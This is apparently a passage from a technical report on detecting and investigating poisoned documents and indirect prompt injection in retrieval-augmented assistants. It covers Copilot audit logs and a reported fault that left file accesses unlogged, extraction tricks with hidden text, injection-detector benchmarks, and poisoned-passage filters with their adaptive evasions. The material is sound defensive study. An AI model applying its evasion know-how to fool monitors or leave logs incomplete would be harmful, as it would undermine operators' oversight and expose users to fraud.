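### What Copilot's audit log contains

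Microsoft 365 Copilot automatically produces an audit record of each interaction if the organisation has enabled auditing. According to Microsoft, the record contains the user, the time, the application and references to the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed. For each resource, the record can include an identifier, an address, a name, a file type, the action Copilot took, whether it succeeded and any policy that blocked it. If a file has a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", the record includes the label's identifier.

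This record would help someone investigating the supplier fraud, who could search for the payments policy and list everyone whose Copilot requests accessed it that evening. The sensitivity labels would help more with stolen information. For instance, they could show that a routine question about a supplier led Copilot to open several restricted financial files. They wouldn't help the investigator decide whether a file was genuine, because a label describes how confidential a document is, not who wrote the latest version.

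The most relevant field is a true-or-false flag called XPIADetected. XPIA stands for cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection. The flag is recorded for each resource, so an investigator can see which file or email triggered it. A value of "false" means only that Microsoft's detector found nothing, so its reliability depends on the detector's accuracy. Even a perfect injection detector should leave the flag at "false" for the payments policy, which contained a false bank account number but no instructions to the model.

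The flag is also easy to miss because a formal list of fields in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* doesn't include it. A programmer who built a monitor from that page alone might never look for it.

Neither page describes a field for the text of a passage, its score or rank, or the version of the document. The log lists the user's question and Copilot's answer by identifier, without their wording. A separate Microsoft interface lets a company export the text of the questions and answers and the resources Copilot accessed. An investigator could then establish that Copilot gave the account number ending in 9032 and had accessed the payments policy, but she would still have to find out what the policy said at 17:10. If the company keeps old versions of its files, she can look up the one from that time, but Copilot may have read a slightly older copy from its search index.

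Microsoft's sample Copilot records leave some available fields unfilled. The sample that names a model omits its version, although the format has a field for it. In another sample, someone uses Copilot in Word, and the list of accessed resources is empty. The Word document appears under a separate heading for what the user was working on, so a search of the resource list would miss it. The record doesn't show whether Copilot read the document. The documented sign of a web search is the name of the search plugin, which doesn't identify the pages Copilot read.

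The table compares the fields that the documentation describes.

| Record | OpenTelemetry retrieval span | OpenInference retriever span | Copilot audit record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search query | Opt-in | Optional | Identifier of the user's message only |
| Document identifier | Opt-in | Optional | Included |
| Relevance score | Opt-in | Optional | No field described |
| Passage text | No field required; may appear in the model's recorded input | Optional | No field described |
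| Author, version, text hash and ingestion time | No dedicated fields | Only if the developer adds them to the metadata | No fields described |
| Injection warning | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | True-or-false flag for each resource |

Companies that use non-Microsoft AI applications can't assume they have equivalent logs. Microsoft charges separately to audit these applications and keeps the records for 180 days. That would be long enough for a supplier to notice an unpaid invoice, but the records would exist only if the customer had switched on logging before the fraud.

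### The 2025 fault in Copilot's log

These records are useful only if the software writes them. In July 2025, a researcher at the security-training company Pistachio was testing a product that depended on Copilot's audit log and noticed that some entries were incomplete. Copilot had read a file and returned its contents, but the log didn't record the access. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, published that August, explains that the fault could occur by chance and that a user could also cause it deliberately.

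The researcher reported the vulnerability to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Microsoft declined to give it a CVE number, the usual public identifier for a software vulnerability, on the grounds that the fix would reach Copilot automatically and customers had nothing to install. According to Pistachio, Microsoft also said it had no plans to tell customers. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

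This account comes from the discoverer and includes no estimate of how many records were affected. Pistachio's conclusion that any organisation using Copilot before the fix probably has an incomplete log may be too strong, but a customer cannot easily check whether an old log is complete. The fix prevents further omissions but does not restore the missing entries, so the lack of notice matters to anyone investigating an incident from before August 2025.

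In the supplier case, a fault like this could cause a search for everyone who received the false policy to miss some employees, who might then pay the thief. If the missing entry belonged to the original request, the investigator might also conclude that Copilot had used no document and had invented the account number, because the log would show the same list of resources as for a request that read nothing.

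An operator can find such gaps only by comparing the log with something independent of it. Copilot's normal design makes this harder. Pistachio explains that when a user reads a file through Copilot, the log records a Copilot interaction instead of an ordinary file access. When the Copilot entry was incomplete, there was therefore no ordinary entry to check it against. The export interface may not be independent either, since it could draw on the same internal list of resources.

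Companies that build their own RAG pipeline have more options. The index can log every search and the identifiers it returned, while the assistant separately logs the passages it received. If the index recorded 1,000 searches in a day and the assistant recorded only 990, the ten missing from the assistant's log need to be explained. The two logs should come from separate software with separate accounts, because a single fault or intruder could otherwise affect both.

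Customers of a hosted assistant can instead run regular tests. They use a test account to ask about documents with known identifiers, and a script checks that each one appears in the log. If a fault affects 2% of requests at random, 100 test questions have about an 87% chance of encountering it. Faults that occur only in unusual conditions are harder to find this way, so the tests should cover different applications, file types and kinds of question.

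These checks are still needed when the log is protected from tampering. The hash chain in Shah and Kathrotia's design would reveal that someone had changed or deleted an entry, but it would still be intact if the software had never written the entry.

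## What do document filters and guardrail models miss?

Logs help a company investigate fraud after it happens, while filters are meant to prevent it by blocking or flagging suspicious text as it moves through the pipeline. Many filters are small language models trained to recognise attacks, and a monitor can record their results in the trace. How useful those results are depends on which text the filter checked and what its developers trained it to find.

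### Where filters sit

An operator can filter the user's question, documents at ingestion, retrieved passages or the answer. A chatbot without retrieval needs only the question and answer filters, and a company that later adds retrieval may not add the others. In the supplier case, those two filters would have passed a routine question and an account number, and no filter would have checked the payments policy.

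A filter at ingestion checks each document once, so the check can be slow and thorough. But it misses chunks written directly to the index, and a document that passed an old filter stays in the corpus until the operator scans it again with a newer one. A filter on retrieved passages covers both cases because it runs on every request, just before context assembly. This check has to be fast because the user is waiting for an answer. It also receives only short pieces of text without the original file, so it can't compare the text with how the file looks to a reader.

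### The page a person sees and the text a parser extracts

A clerk who approves documents before ingestion sees a formatted page in Word or Excel, but the model usually gets only the text that an extractor takes from the underlying file. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget spreadsheet that stores a total of 1,000,000 but displays it as $1,000, using Excel's option to show figures in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors Li tested returned 1,000,000, so the assistant could report a million-dollar budget after the clerk approved what looked like a thousand-dollar one.

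Li tested ten widely used extractors on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and found 31 kinds of location where at least one extractor's output differed from the normal view. In 19 of them, an extractor returned text that a reader wouldn't see. In the other 12, an extractor dropped visible text, such as a footer with a pump's pressure limit.

Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, define what a faithful extraction would require. Let V(D) be the claims a person can see in document D and X(D) the claims in the extracted text, counting only those that would affect the user's task. In simplified notation, the extraction is sound if

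X(D) ⊆ V(D)

meaning that the text adds nothing to the page. It is complete if

V(D) ⊆ X(D)

meaning that the text leaves nothing out. The PDF standard guarantees neither, because it lets software display a page and extract its text by separate routes. Liu and Ming built 25 test cases in which the two disagree. Each of the seven commercial AI services they tested was exposed to between 12 and 21 of them.

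The most direct test on RAG systems is *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025), which ran five popular data loaders on manipulated Word, HTML and PDF files and measured a 74.4% attack success rate across 357 scenarios. The paper also reported high attack success rates on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

Newer products have the same weakness. In October 2026, Li gave manipulated Office files to four chat assistants and four coding agents. An attack counted as successful only if the reply adopted the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy. The attacks succeeded in 64% of 400 trials, and each product failed on at least one of the five attacks. How a product read the file mattered more than which company made it. Google's Gemini assistant failed in every trial, while its coding agent Antigravity, which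 often unpacked the file and inspected its parts, failed in 22%. Li used only a few documents per attack, so this contrast is more informative than the exact percentages.

In a separate experiment, Li kept the model and question fixed and changed only the extracted text. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 all gave the false answer in every trial with the manipulated text and the correct answer in every trial with the clean text. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated invoice total against the individual items, but the extractor had inflated those too, so the sum matched.

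A filter that reads the extracted text also receives any hidden words, usually with nothing marking them as hidden. Some PDF tools try to remove hidden text, but Liu and Ming found that the filters they tested covered only certain constructions. In several of their cases, the page was fully visible but the extractor returned something else, so there was no hidden text to remove. Flagging every file with unseen content would also cause many false alarms. In Li's sample of 2,229 real files, 71% of presentations had speaker notes and 7% of Word documents had hidden text.

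It makes more sense to compare what a reader would see with what the extractor outputs. Li's defence, Prism, works out the reader's view from the rules of the file format and can flag any difference. It flagged 5 of 193 benign files (2.6%), some of which did contain text outside the visible slide. The basic check takes about half a millisecond per document. Layouts that the format's rules don't fully determine, including most presentations, need a second check that takes about 12 seconds. That is tolerable at ingestion but far too slow while a user waits. In one test, the basic check missed extremely small text.

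Such a comparison would also have passed the payments policy. The thief typed the false account number where anyone could read it.

### What an injection classifier looks for

An injection classifier is usually a small language model that its developers have trained on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. It gives each text x a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and the filter flags the text if

s(x) ≥ t

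where t is a threshold, often 0.5. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed attacks. The fifteen detectors in Liu (2026), *Passing the Test You Trained On*, accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Unless the operator splits up a longer document, many of them ignore the rest.

The attacks in the training data contain instructions, such as an order to disregard earlier directions or forward a file. The thief's edit contained no instruction, only a claim that a genuine notice could have made in the same words. A classifier that uses only the text gives both notices the same score s(x), so no threshold can separate the false notice from a genuine one. Li reasons that injection detectors would also miss the manipulated Office files, because the files contain no instructions. Some detectors instead check a passage for statistical oddities.

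Legitimate documents often contain instructions, such as the steps staff should follow in a payments policy or the commands to type in a software manual. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its defences needlessly filtered or scrutinised 5.7% of legitimate retrievals, mostly because the text resembled instructions.

### How accurate are the detectors?

Developers normally test detectors on public benchmarks, and Liu checked whether those scores predict performance elsewhere. Two of the three test sets came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate assistants doing office work and customer service. To get outputs known to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct steps for each task without a language model. Liu then planted instructions in the data, replayed the steps and labelled any output that changed as an attack. The third set, BIPIA, contains emails,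 tables and programming answers, and is probably the closest of the three to the passages in a RAG system.

The table shows five of the fifteen detectors. The detection columns give the share of attacks caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless texts. The last two columns give the false positive rate at the default threshold.

| Detector | Detection, BIPIA | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench |
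|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

PIGuard did best of all fifteen on BIPIA but was nearly useless on AgentDojo. It even gave the maximum score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. Its developers trained it on 1,116 BIPIA texts, though not on the attacks in Liu's test. They also trained it on most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of those instructions and 55.8% of those missing from its training data, so training on the wording gave it no advantage once the surrounding text changed.

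A detector can fail in the same way by learning the subject matter of its training data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes training a detector that flagged essentially every document from outside its original domain, harmless or not.

The low BIPIA scores may make the other detectors look worse than they are. *Confidently Wrong* notes that many of BIPIA's planted instructions are harmless requests, such as recommending a book, and that a detector that ignores them is arguably right. Liu found these unrelated tasks the hardest group to detect. However, Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks, and attacks tailored to a particular detector should be more successful.

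*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found similarly poor results on a different collection. ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of indirect injections with a false positive rate of 4.2%, while another detector, Deepset v2, caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. The paper proposes a competing detector, so its comparison isn't neutral, but its ProtectAI figures broadly agree with Liu's. It also tested a general language model as a judge. Depending on which of four prompts it received, the judge caught 11% to 93% of indirect injections, and its false positive rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%.

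Even a 1% false positive rate is a burden when each request involves several passages. If the filter checks five passages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

or about 490 requests out of every 10,000. An operator can reduce false alarms by cleaning up the text first. Removing markup from software documentation cut PIGuard's false positive rate on those files from 24.6% to 5.6%. Liu found that similar clean-up on AgentDojo did little for detection once the threshold was strict, however.

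### Do retrieved passages change a guardrail's verdict?

Guardrail models such as Meta's Llama Guard have a different job from injection classifiers. They judge whether a question or an answer is harmful, for example because it asks for or gives help with a crime. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether ordinary retrieved text affects that judgement. They gave 6,795 harmful questions to five models (Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss), first alone and then with five relevant, harmless passages from Wikipedia. The verdict should have stayed the same, since the passages did nothing to make the question safer. They measured

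flip rate = verdicts that changed / all cases

and found an average of 10.9%, with a range of 3% to 24% across the models. On average, 72% of the changes were from a correct verdict to a wrong one. She and colleagues then had the guardrails judge 54,179 answers in the same two ways, and 8.4% of those verdicts changed. They checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

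A model that starts out mostly right has few wrong verdicts to correct, which partly explains why a high share of the changes were for the worse. On harmless questions, about 14% of verdicts changed, and most of those changes were improvements. Encyclopaedia text seems to make a guardrail more likely to judge any question safe, which helps with harmless questions but makes it more likely to miss harmful ones.

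A single passage was enough to cause much of the effect. Asking the larger GPT-oss model to reason for longer lowered its flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved documents reduced changes in several cases, but for four of the five models judging questions, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

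The study used only harmless passages, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could change the guardrail's verdicts with deliberately chosen text. It also doesn't test false facts, which this kind of guardrail isn't designed to find. It does show that a guardrail tested on questions alone may perform differently inside a RAG pipeline. The operator could give the guardrail only the question, which avoids this problem, but another filter would then have to check the passages. In either case, the trace should include the exact text the guardrail judged, because "safe" may refer to the question alone or to the question with five passages attached.

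### The case for filters as one layer

Filter developers often present filters as one layer among several. Filters work without changes to the model, and even an imperfect filter forces an attacker to avoid obvious instructions. Liu, who doesn't sell a detector, also recommends combining filters with designs that limit what untrusted text can make an assistant do.

*ResumeShield* (2026), a defence for software that screens job applications, shows how much layers other than document filtering can matter. Its detector caught 94.4% of 72 manipulated documents and flagged none of 32 honest ones, although with so few honest documents the true false positive rate could be as high as about 9%. Every attack succeeded when there was no defence. Removing suspected instructions cut the attack success rate to 61.1%, and three filtering stages together cut it to 16.7%. A "fence" that separates the application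 from the system's own instructions cut it to zero without any filtering, so the filters added no further protection in this test. These are the developers' own results on a small test, and the 100% success rate without a defence suggests an easy target.

Adding filters helps less if they miss the same attacks. Two filters that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 4% if their errors were independent. On BIPIA's unrelated tasks, however, Liu found that PIGuard caught 93% of attacks and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, while no other approach caught more than 20%. Combining several of those other approaches would miss about as many of these attacks as using one alone.

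An investigator reading the filter's log can work out how much a pass is worth by dividing the share of attacks that pass by the share of honest texts that pass. For Horizon-Labs on AgentDojo, at a 1% false positive rate, this is

(1 − 0.822) / 0.99 ≈ 0.18

so a pass reduces the odds of a planted instruction to about a fifth of what they were. On BIPIA the figure is 0.63, which is much weaker evidence. For a false account number in the same words as a genuine notice, the figure is exactly 1, so a pass is no evidence either way.

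## Can poisoned passages be recognised before the model answers?

Injection classifiers look for instructions in a passage, while some other detectors check whether it is oddly worded, has an unusual embedding, or fits with the other passages the retriever returned. Checking for fit could at least detect that the false payments policy, which gave an account ending in 9032, conflicted with the supplier register and an invoice, which both gave 4417.

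### Signals in the passages

The table lists four signals. Each relies on an assumption about the attacker, and each also occurs in honest text.

| Signal | Assumption about the attacker | Honest text that also triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable wording | Plants text that no fluent writer would produce | Part numbers, tables, new names in breaking news |
| Unusual embedding | Shapes the text to suit the retriever, which moves its embedding away from honest ones | A page on a new subject; a help page that repeats the customer's question |
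| Near-duplicates | Plants several similar texts for one question | One agency report on many news sites; several copies of a corrected policy |
| Disagreement | Controls only a minority of the retrieved passages | The first report of breaking news; a corrected policy retrieved with old copies |

The usual measure of improbable wording is perplexity. A language model reads the passage and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens,

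perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Near-gibberish that a program has optimised for retrieval has a much higher perplexity. However, attackers can have a language model write the false claim, and Munir and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that such text is often more fluent than genuine web pages. Replacing account number 4417 with 9032 would barely change the policy's perplexity, because the two numbers are about equally unpredictable.

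The simplest embedding check measures the embedding's length. If the retriever ranks chunks by dot product, a longer embedding can get a higher score, so an attacker has a reason to lengthen it. Cosine similarity removes that advantage. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on Natural Questions, one attack succeeded on 97% of questions with the dot product and on none with cosine similarity. But the check may partly measure document length, because Xian and colleagues found that longer documents have longer embeddings in Contriever, a widely used retriever.

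Looking for near-duplicates makes sense against the original PoisonedRAG attack, which planted five texts per question, but not against attacks that need only one. Disagreement between passages can reveal a single planted text if enough unpoisoned passages address the same point. In the supplier case, only three of the five passages gave an account number, so the majority was two to one.

### A detector based on embedding directions

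At ICML, a major machine-learning conference, Xian and colleagues presented a more refined embedding check in 2025. They began by investigating why poisoned passages rank so highly. In the attack they studied, the attacker copies a likely question and adds the harmful text after it. The added text might be expected to pull the embedding away from the question and lower the score. Instead, it mostly moves the embedding at right angles to the question's own. If q is the question, p the added text and f the encoder, then

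f(q followed by p) ≈ f(q) + v, where v · f(q) ≈ 0

The dot product with the question therefore hardly changes. The kettle question had the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the added text contributes v = (−0.4, 0.3), which is at right angles to the question's embedding. Adding the two gives the poisoned chunk the embedding (0.2, 1.1). Its score is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.00, which is higher than the returns policy's score of 0.96.

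This pattern appears when the embeddings of q and p are already close to perpendicular, which is common even for texts on related subjects. The average angle between the shift and the question's embedding was 93° to 99° in measurements on two retrievers. With Contriever, the five highest-ranked unpoisoned passages were about 70° away from the question on average, so a poisoned passage can be much less similar to the question than a copy of it and still outrank them.

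The detector uses this difference. The operator first collects clean documents related to the questions that need protection, known as the anchor set, and calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their embeddings. The covariance matrix describes how much the embeddings vary in each direction. A new document with embedding x gets the score

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where honest documents vary little. Suppose honest embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A document 0.5 from the mean in the first direction scores 0.25, while one 0.5 from the mean in the second scores 25, even though both are the same ordinary distance from the mean. Inverting Σ is often unstable because embeddings have so many dimensions, so the method blends Σ with a matrix that has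 the same variance in every direction.

The detector separated poisoned from clean documents almost perfectly in nearly all of the paper's medical and legal tests. It also filtered out more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's texts. The threshold is the score that 95% of the anchor documents fall below, so about 5% of them exceed it. If other clean documents exceed it at the same rate, an operator who screens a million of them at ingestion would have to review about 50,000. Documents on subjects missing from the anchor set would probably exceed the threshold more often.

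The method also requires the operator to know in advance which questions to protect. It would probably miss the false payments policy, because the thief copied no question and changed little more than an account number on a real page. The page's embedding would have changed little.

### Three filters in sequence

Munir and colleagues' system, TRIS, checks passages after retrieval and before context assembly. It has a clustering filter, a wording filter and an optional consistency check.

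The clustering filter gives each passage a new embedding from a second model, sorts the passages into three groups and keeps the largest group. The wording filter compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards the passage if the overlap exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This targets attackers who copy the question into their passages to make them rank highly. For the consistency check, a language model answers the question without any passages, then compares each passage's claim with that answer. TRIS drops a passage only if it strongly contradicts the model's answer and shows no sign of a legitimate update. TRIS keeps the passage if the model is uncertain.

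Munir and colleagues tested TRIS on 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five planted texts per question and 50 retrieved passages. The answers came from GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. The table shows results for the default setup, which relies mainly on the first two filters.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIS | Accuracy under attack, no defence | Accuracy under attack, TRIS | Accuracy with no attack or defence |
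|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 33% | 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 13% | 58% | 74% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 32% | 76% | 82% |

Accuracy fell the most on HotpotQA. Its questions require facts from more than one document, so useful passages can look unrelated to each other, and the filters remove some of them.

The wording filter provided most of the protection on Natural Questions. Alone, it cut the attack success rate from 67% to 4%, while clustering alone cut it to 33% and the consistency check alone had no effect. Munir and colleagues had expected clustering with a second embedding model to help because attackers optimise their text for the retriever's model. When they used the retriever's model for clustering instead, the results didn't differ significantly, and they report this as a negative result about their design.

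The wording filter did little against an attacker who had full access to the retriever and could optimise the text without copying the question. Clustering and the consistency check together reduced that attack's success rate from about 74% to 27.8%.

TRIS also needs many passages. With only five, attacks succeeded on 85% to 93% of questions, which Munir and colleagues attribute to unreliable clustering. Five planted texts could also fill all five places, leaving no unpoisoned passage to keep. If the filters would remove every passage, TRIS passes them all to the model and logs a warning. A monitor should treat that warning as an alarm, since the model is about to answer from text the filters would have removed.

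The consistency check compares passages with what the model learned in training. In a small test with ten questions about later events, it didn't wrongly drop any of the 50 clean passages, because the model couldn't answer the questions from its training and the check therefore abstained. A fact that has changed since training is harder to handle, because the model may confidently give an outdated answer. TRIS is designed to keep legitimate updates, but an attacker can present a false claim as an update, as the thief did by writing that the supplier had changed banks.

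### Majority agreement and its certificate

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, compare the retrieved passages with each other instead of with the model's beliefs. A separate encoder reads the question alone and then the question with each passage. For passage pᵢ, the change in the encoder's internal state is

δᵢ = h(q, pᵢ) − h(q)

where h is the list of numbers in the encoder's last layer. The method keeps the parts of this list that respond most to the passages and limits unusually large changes. It then subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the topic that all the passages share. What remains, zᵢ, is meant to represent the position each passage takes on the question.

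The next step finds the geometric median c, the point with the smallest total distance to all the zᵢ. Like an ordinary median, it resists extreme values. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 22, but the median is 3. Each passage then gets the score

dᵢ = (1 − λ)(1 − cos(zᵢ, c)) + λℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the average distance from the passage to its nearest neighbours, and λ sets the balance between the two terms according to how widely each varies. The method finds the score that at least half the passages fall within, raises it by up to a factor of two, and flags any passage above the result. At most half of the retrieved passages go to the model, even when nobody has attacked the system, so a monitor should count only the flagged passages as suspicious and not everything the method leaves out.

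Quan and colleagues prove that this filter removes every poisoned passage if fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned, the honest passages change the encoder's state in similar ways, and every poisoned passage differs from every honest one by a large enough margin. The model then receives exactly half of the retrieved passages, rounded up. The guarantee covers only which passages reach the model, so the answer could still be wrong. An operator also can't check the margin without already knowing which passages are poisoned, and the paper doesn't claim that every false document meets it.

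The conditions turn out to be very strict. One of them requires the average of the honest zᵢ to be longer than

k / (k − 2k′) × Δ

where k is the number of retrieved passages, k′ is the number poisoned and Δ is the largest distance between any two honest zᵢ. With one poisoned passage in ten, the multiplier is 1.25. Since the method has subtracted the average, the ten zᵢ add up to zero, so the average of the nine honest ones is only a ninth as long as the poisoned one. It follows that the poisoned passage must be more than 12.5 times as far from the honest average as any two honest passages are from each other. Ordinary search results probably vary too much for this to happen often, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

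Those experiments used 100 questions from each of the same three datasets, ten retrieved passages and usually one poisoned passage. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 40% to 4% on Natural Questions, from 60% to 9% on HotpotQA and from 34% to 5% on MS-MARCO. Across three small models and three attacks, the success rate with the filter never exceeded 11%. However, the filter sometimes made the assistant less accurate when there was no attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO.

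The filter became much less effective as the number of poisoned passages rose. The average attack success rate was 6% with one poisoned passage in ten, 12% with two, 22% with three and 36% with four. Unpoisoned passages were still the majority in every case, so a majority alone doesn't provide the protection the theorem describes.

Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the encoder that an attacker can't erase by rewording the claim. That may be true when the claim conflicts with several good passages, but the encoder can detect only that one passage differs from the others, not which bank account a supplier currently uses. If the supplier changed banks and the company updated only the payments policy, this method would tend to remove the correct account number and keep the old one.

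### How defences performed in the 2025 benchmark

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard question-answering datasets and two enlarged versions of each, one with 5 extra correct texts per targeted question and one with 30. Seven of the attacks are designed to make the model give a particular wrong answer, and six to make it refuse to answer. The table gives attack success rates on the original Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini.

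| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction | CorruptRAG | Refusal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 89% | 87% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Embedding-length filter | 61% | 94% | 90% | 87% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 53% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% | 59% | 1% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 25% | 11% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

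The two filters that look for unusual passages made almost no difference. Neither flagged any clean text on this dataset, but both missed every PoisonedRAG text and 94% of the planted instructions. Zhang and colleagues explain that no single threshold separates poisoned from clean passages in a corpus with many kinds of text. For three other attacks, the perplexity filter's published error rates are inconsistent with its published accuracy, so the attack success rates are more reliable.

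InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages support its answer, and AstuteRAG combines the passages with the model's own knowledge. Both nearly eliminated this refusal attack but did little against PoisonedRAG. RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each passage and combines them, which limits the effect of any one passage. Even so, a quarter or more of the wrong-answer attacks in the table still succeeded against it.

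TrustRAG was the most effective in these tests. It groups similar passages, removes suspicious groups and has the model answer from the remaining text and its own knowledge. On the enlarged datasets, though, the defence often did more damage than the attack. With 30 extra correct texts per question on the SQuAD dataset, a system under PoisonedRAG attack answered 89% of questions correctly without a defence and 53% with TrustRAG. The attack success rate also rose slightly with TrustRAG, from 4% to 6%.

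Honest near-duplicates look like an attack. On the version of Natural Questions with five extra texts per question, TrustRAG flagged between 78% and 100% of the honest texts, depending on the attack. According to its logs, it often discarded every retrieved passage, even when all were honest. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a language model wrote the extra texts and each one begins with the targeted question. But the filter could still mistake copies of a corrected policy on several company pages for an attack.

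Zhang and colleagues conclude that current defences don't provide robust protection. The benchmark doesn't include TRIS or RAGSentinel. Results from separate papers are hard to compare. TrustRAG held PoisonedRAG to 5% on Natural Questions in this benchmark, 2% in the main test by Munir and colleagues, and 9% to 18% in the tests by Quan and colleagues, but the three teams used different models, numbers of passages and settings.

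### Fixed attacks and attackers who know the detector

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, whose designers didn't take the detector into account. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the detector works and changes the text to avoid it. Fixed tests measure protection against attacks already in circulation, but adaptive tests are a better guide to how long that protection will last, since researchers publish their methods and often their code.

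Munir and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker may know nothing about the defence, know its general design, know which second embedding model it uses, or know all its settings. They tested only the first two levels and call the lack of tests at the other two their most important remaining limitation.

Attackers needed to know only the general design to evade the wording filter by paraphrasing the question instead of copying it. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.97 of the five planted texts still reached the top 50, and the filter removed almost nothing. TRIS without its consistency check let 32% of these attacks succeed, compared with 3% when the attackers copied the question. Running the check on every passage reduced the 32% to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added about 16 to 19 seconds per question.

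The clustering filter was imprecise in the same experiment. It removed about 17 of the 50 passages per question, and about 2.5 of those 17 were planted. It therefore removed roughly half of the planted passages and a third of the others, so a removal is weak evidence of an attack.

RAGSentinel's adaptive tests gave the simulated attacker more information, including the encoder that RAGSentinel uses by default. The attacker generated 50 poisoned texts for each question, ran a copy of the filter on them and planted the one most likely to get past a chosen part of it. Success rates rose only slightly, from between 4% and 9% for the ordinary attack on the same model to between 3% and 11%.

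That is encouraging, but choosing from 50 ready-made texts is a limited form of adaptation. The attacker didn't repeatedly rewrite a text in response to its score, and each of the three tests targeted only one part of the filter. Quan and colleagues leave open what would happen if the attacker could query the defender's encoder directly. Their default encoder is publicly available, so an attacker who guessed that the defender was using it could run much the same queries on their own computer.

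### Why most alarms could be false

Even a detector with good test results can produce mostly false alarms, because manipulation may be rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 query in 10,000 is manipulated, and that a detector catches 95% of manipulated queries and has a false positive rate of 1%. The share of alarms that are real is

P(manipulated | alarm) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of queries that are manipulated, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. For a million queries:

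| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated queries | 100 | 100 |
| True alarms | 95 | 95 |
| Missed manipulations | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | about 49% |

If each alarm takes an analyst five minutes to check, the detector with a 1% false positive rate creates about 841 hours of work and the one with a 0.01% rate about 16. Catching more of the manipulated queries would help much less. If a detector caught all 100 but kept the 1% false positive rate, 99% of its alarms would still be false.

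The 1% in this example is for a whole query, and the chance of an error grows with the number of passages. RAGSentinel flagged between 1% and 6% of unpoisoned passages in its tests with Mistral-7B. If its errors were independent, that would mean at least one false flag in 10% to 46% of queries with ten unpoisoned passages. That rate can be acceptable for a filter that drops flagged passages, because the others often contain the same information, but it would be unworkable for a monitor that sends every flagged query to a person.

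Showing that a detector has a false positive rate of 0.01% also takes far more data than these studies used. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, a tester would need about 30,000 honest queries without a false alarm. Those queries should come from the company's own assistant, because the company's policies and product pages may trigger different errors from the encyclopaedia articles in a public dataset.

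An operator could reduce false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree. If each had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, they would both flag only 0.01% of honest queries and would still catch about 90% of manipulated ones. In practice, the same honest text can trigger both. A newly corrected policy may disagree with old copies in the corpus and contradict what the model learned in training, so a consensus filter and a consistency check could both flag it.

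## Can a passage's influence on the answer reveal manipulation?

A passage can read normally, match the question well and still cause a wrong answer. The false payments policy differed from the genuine page by little more than an account number, yet it determined where the company's money went. Several methods therefore rely less on how a passage looks than on its influence, meaning how much it changes the probability of the answer. Some run while the user waits, and others help an investigator after someone complains.

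### Influence by removal

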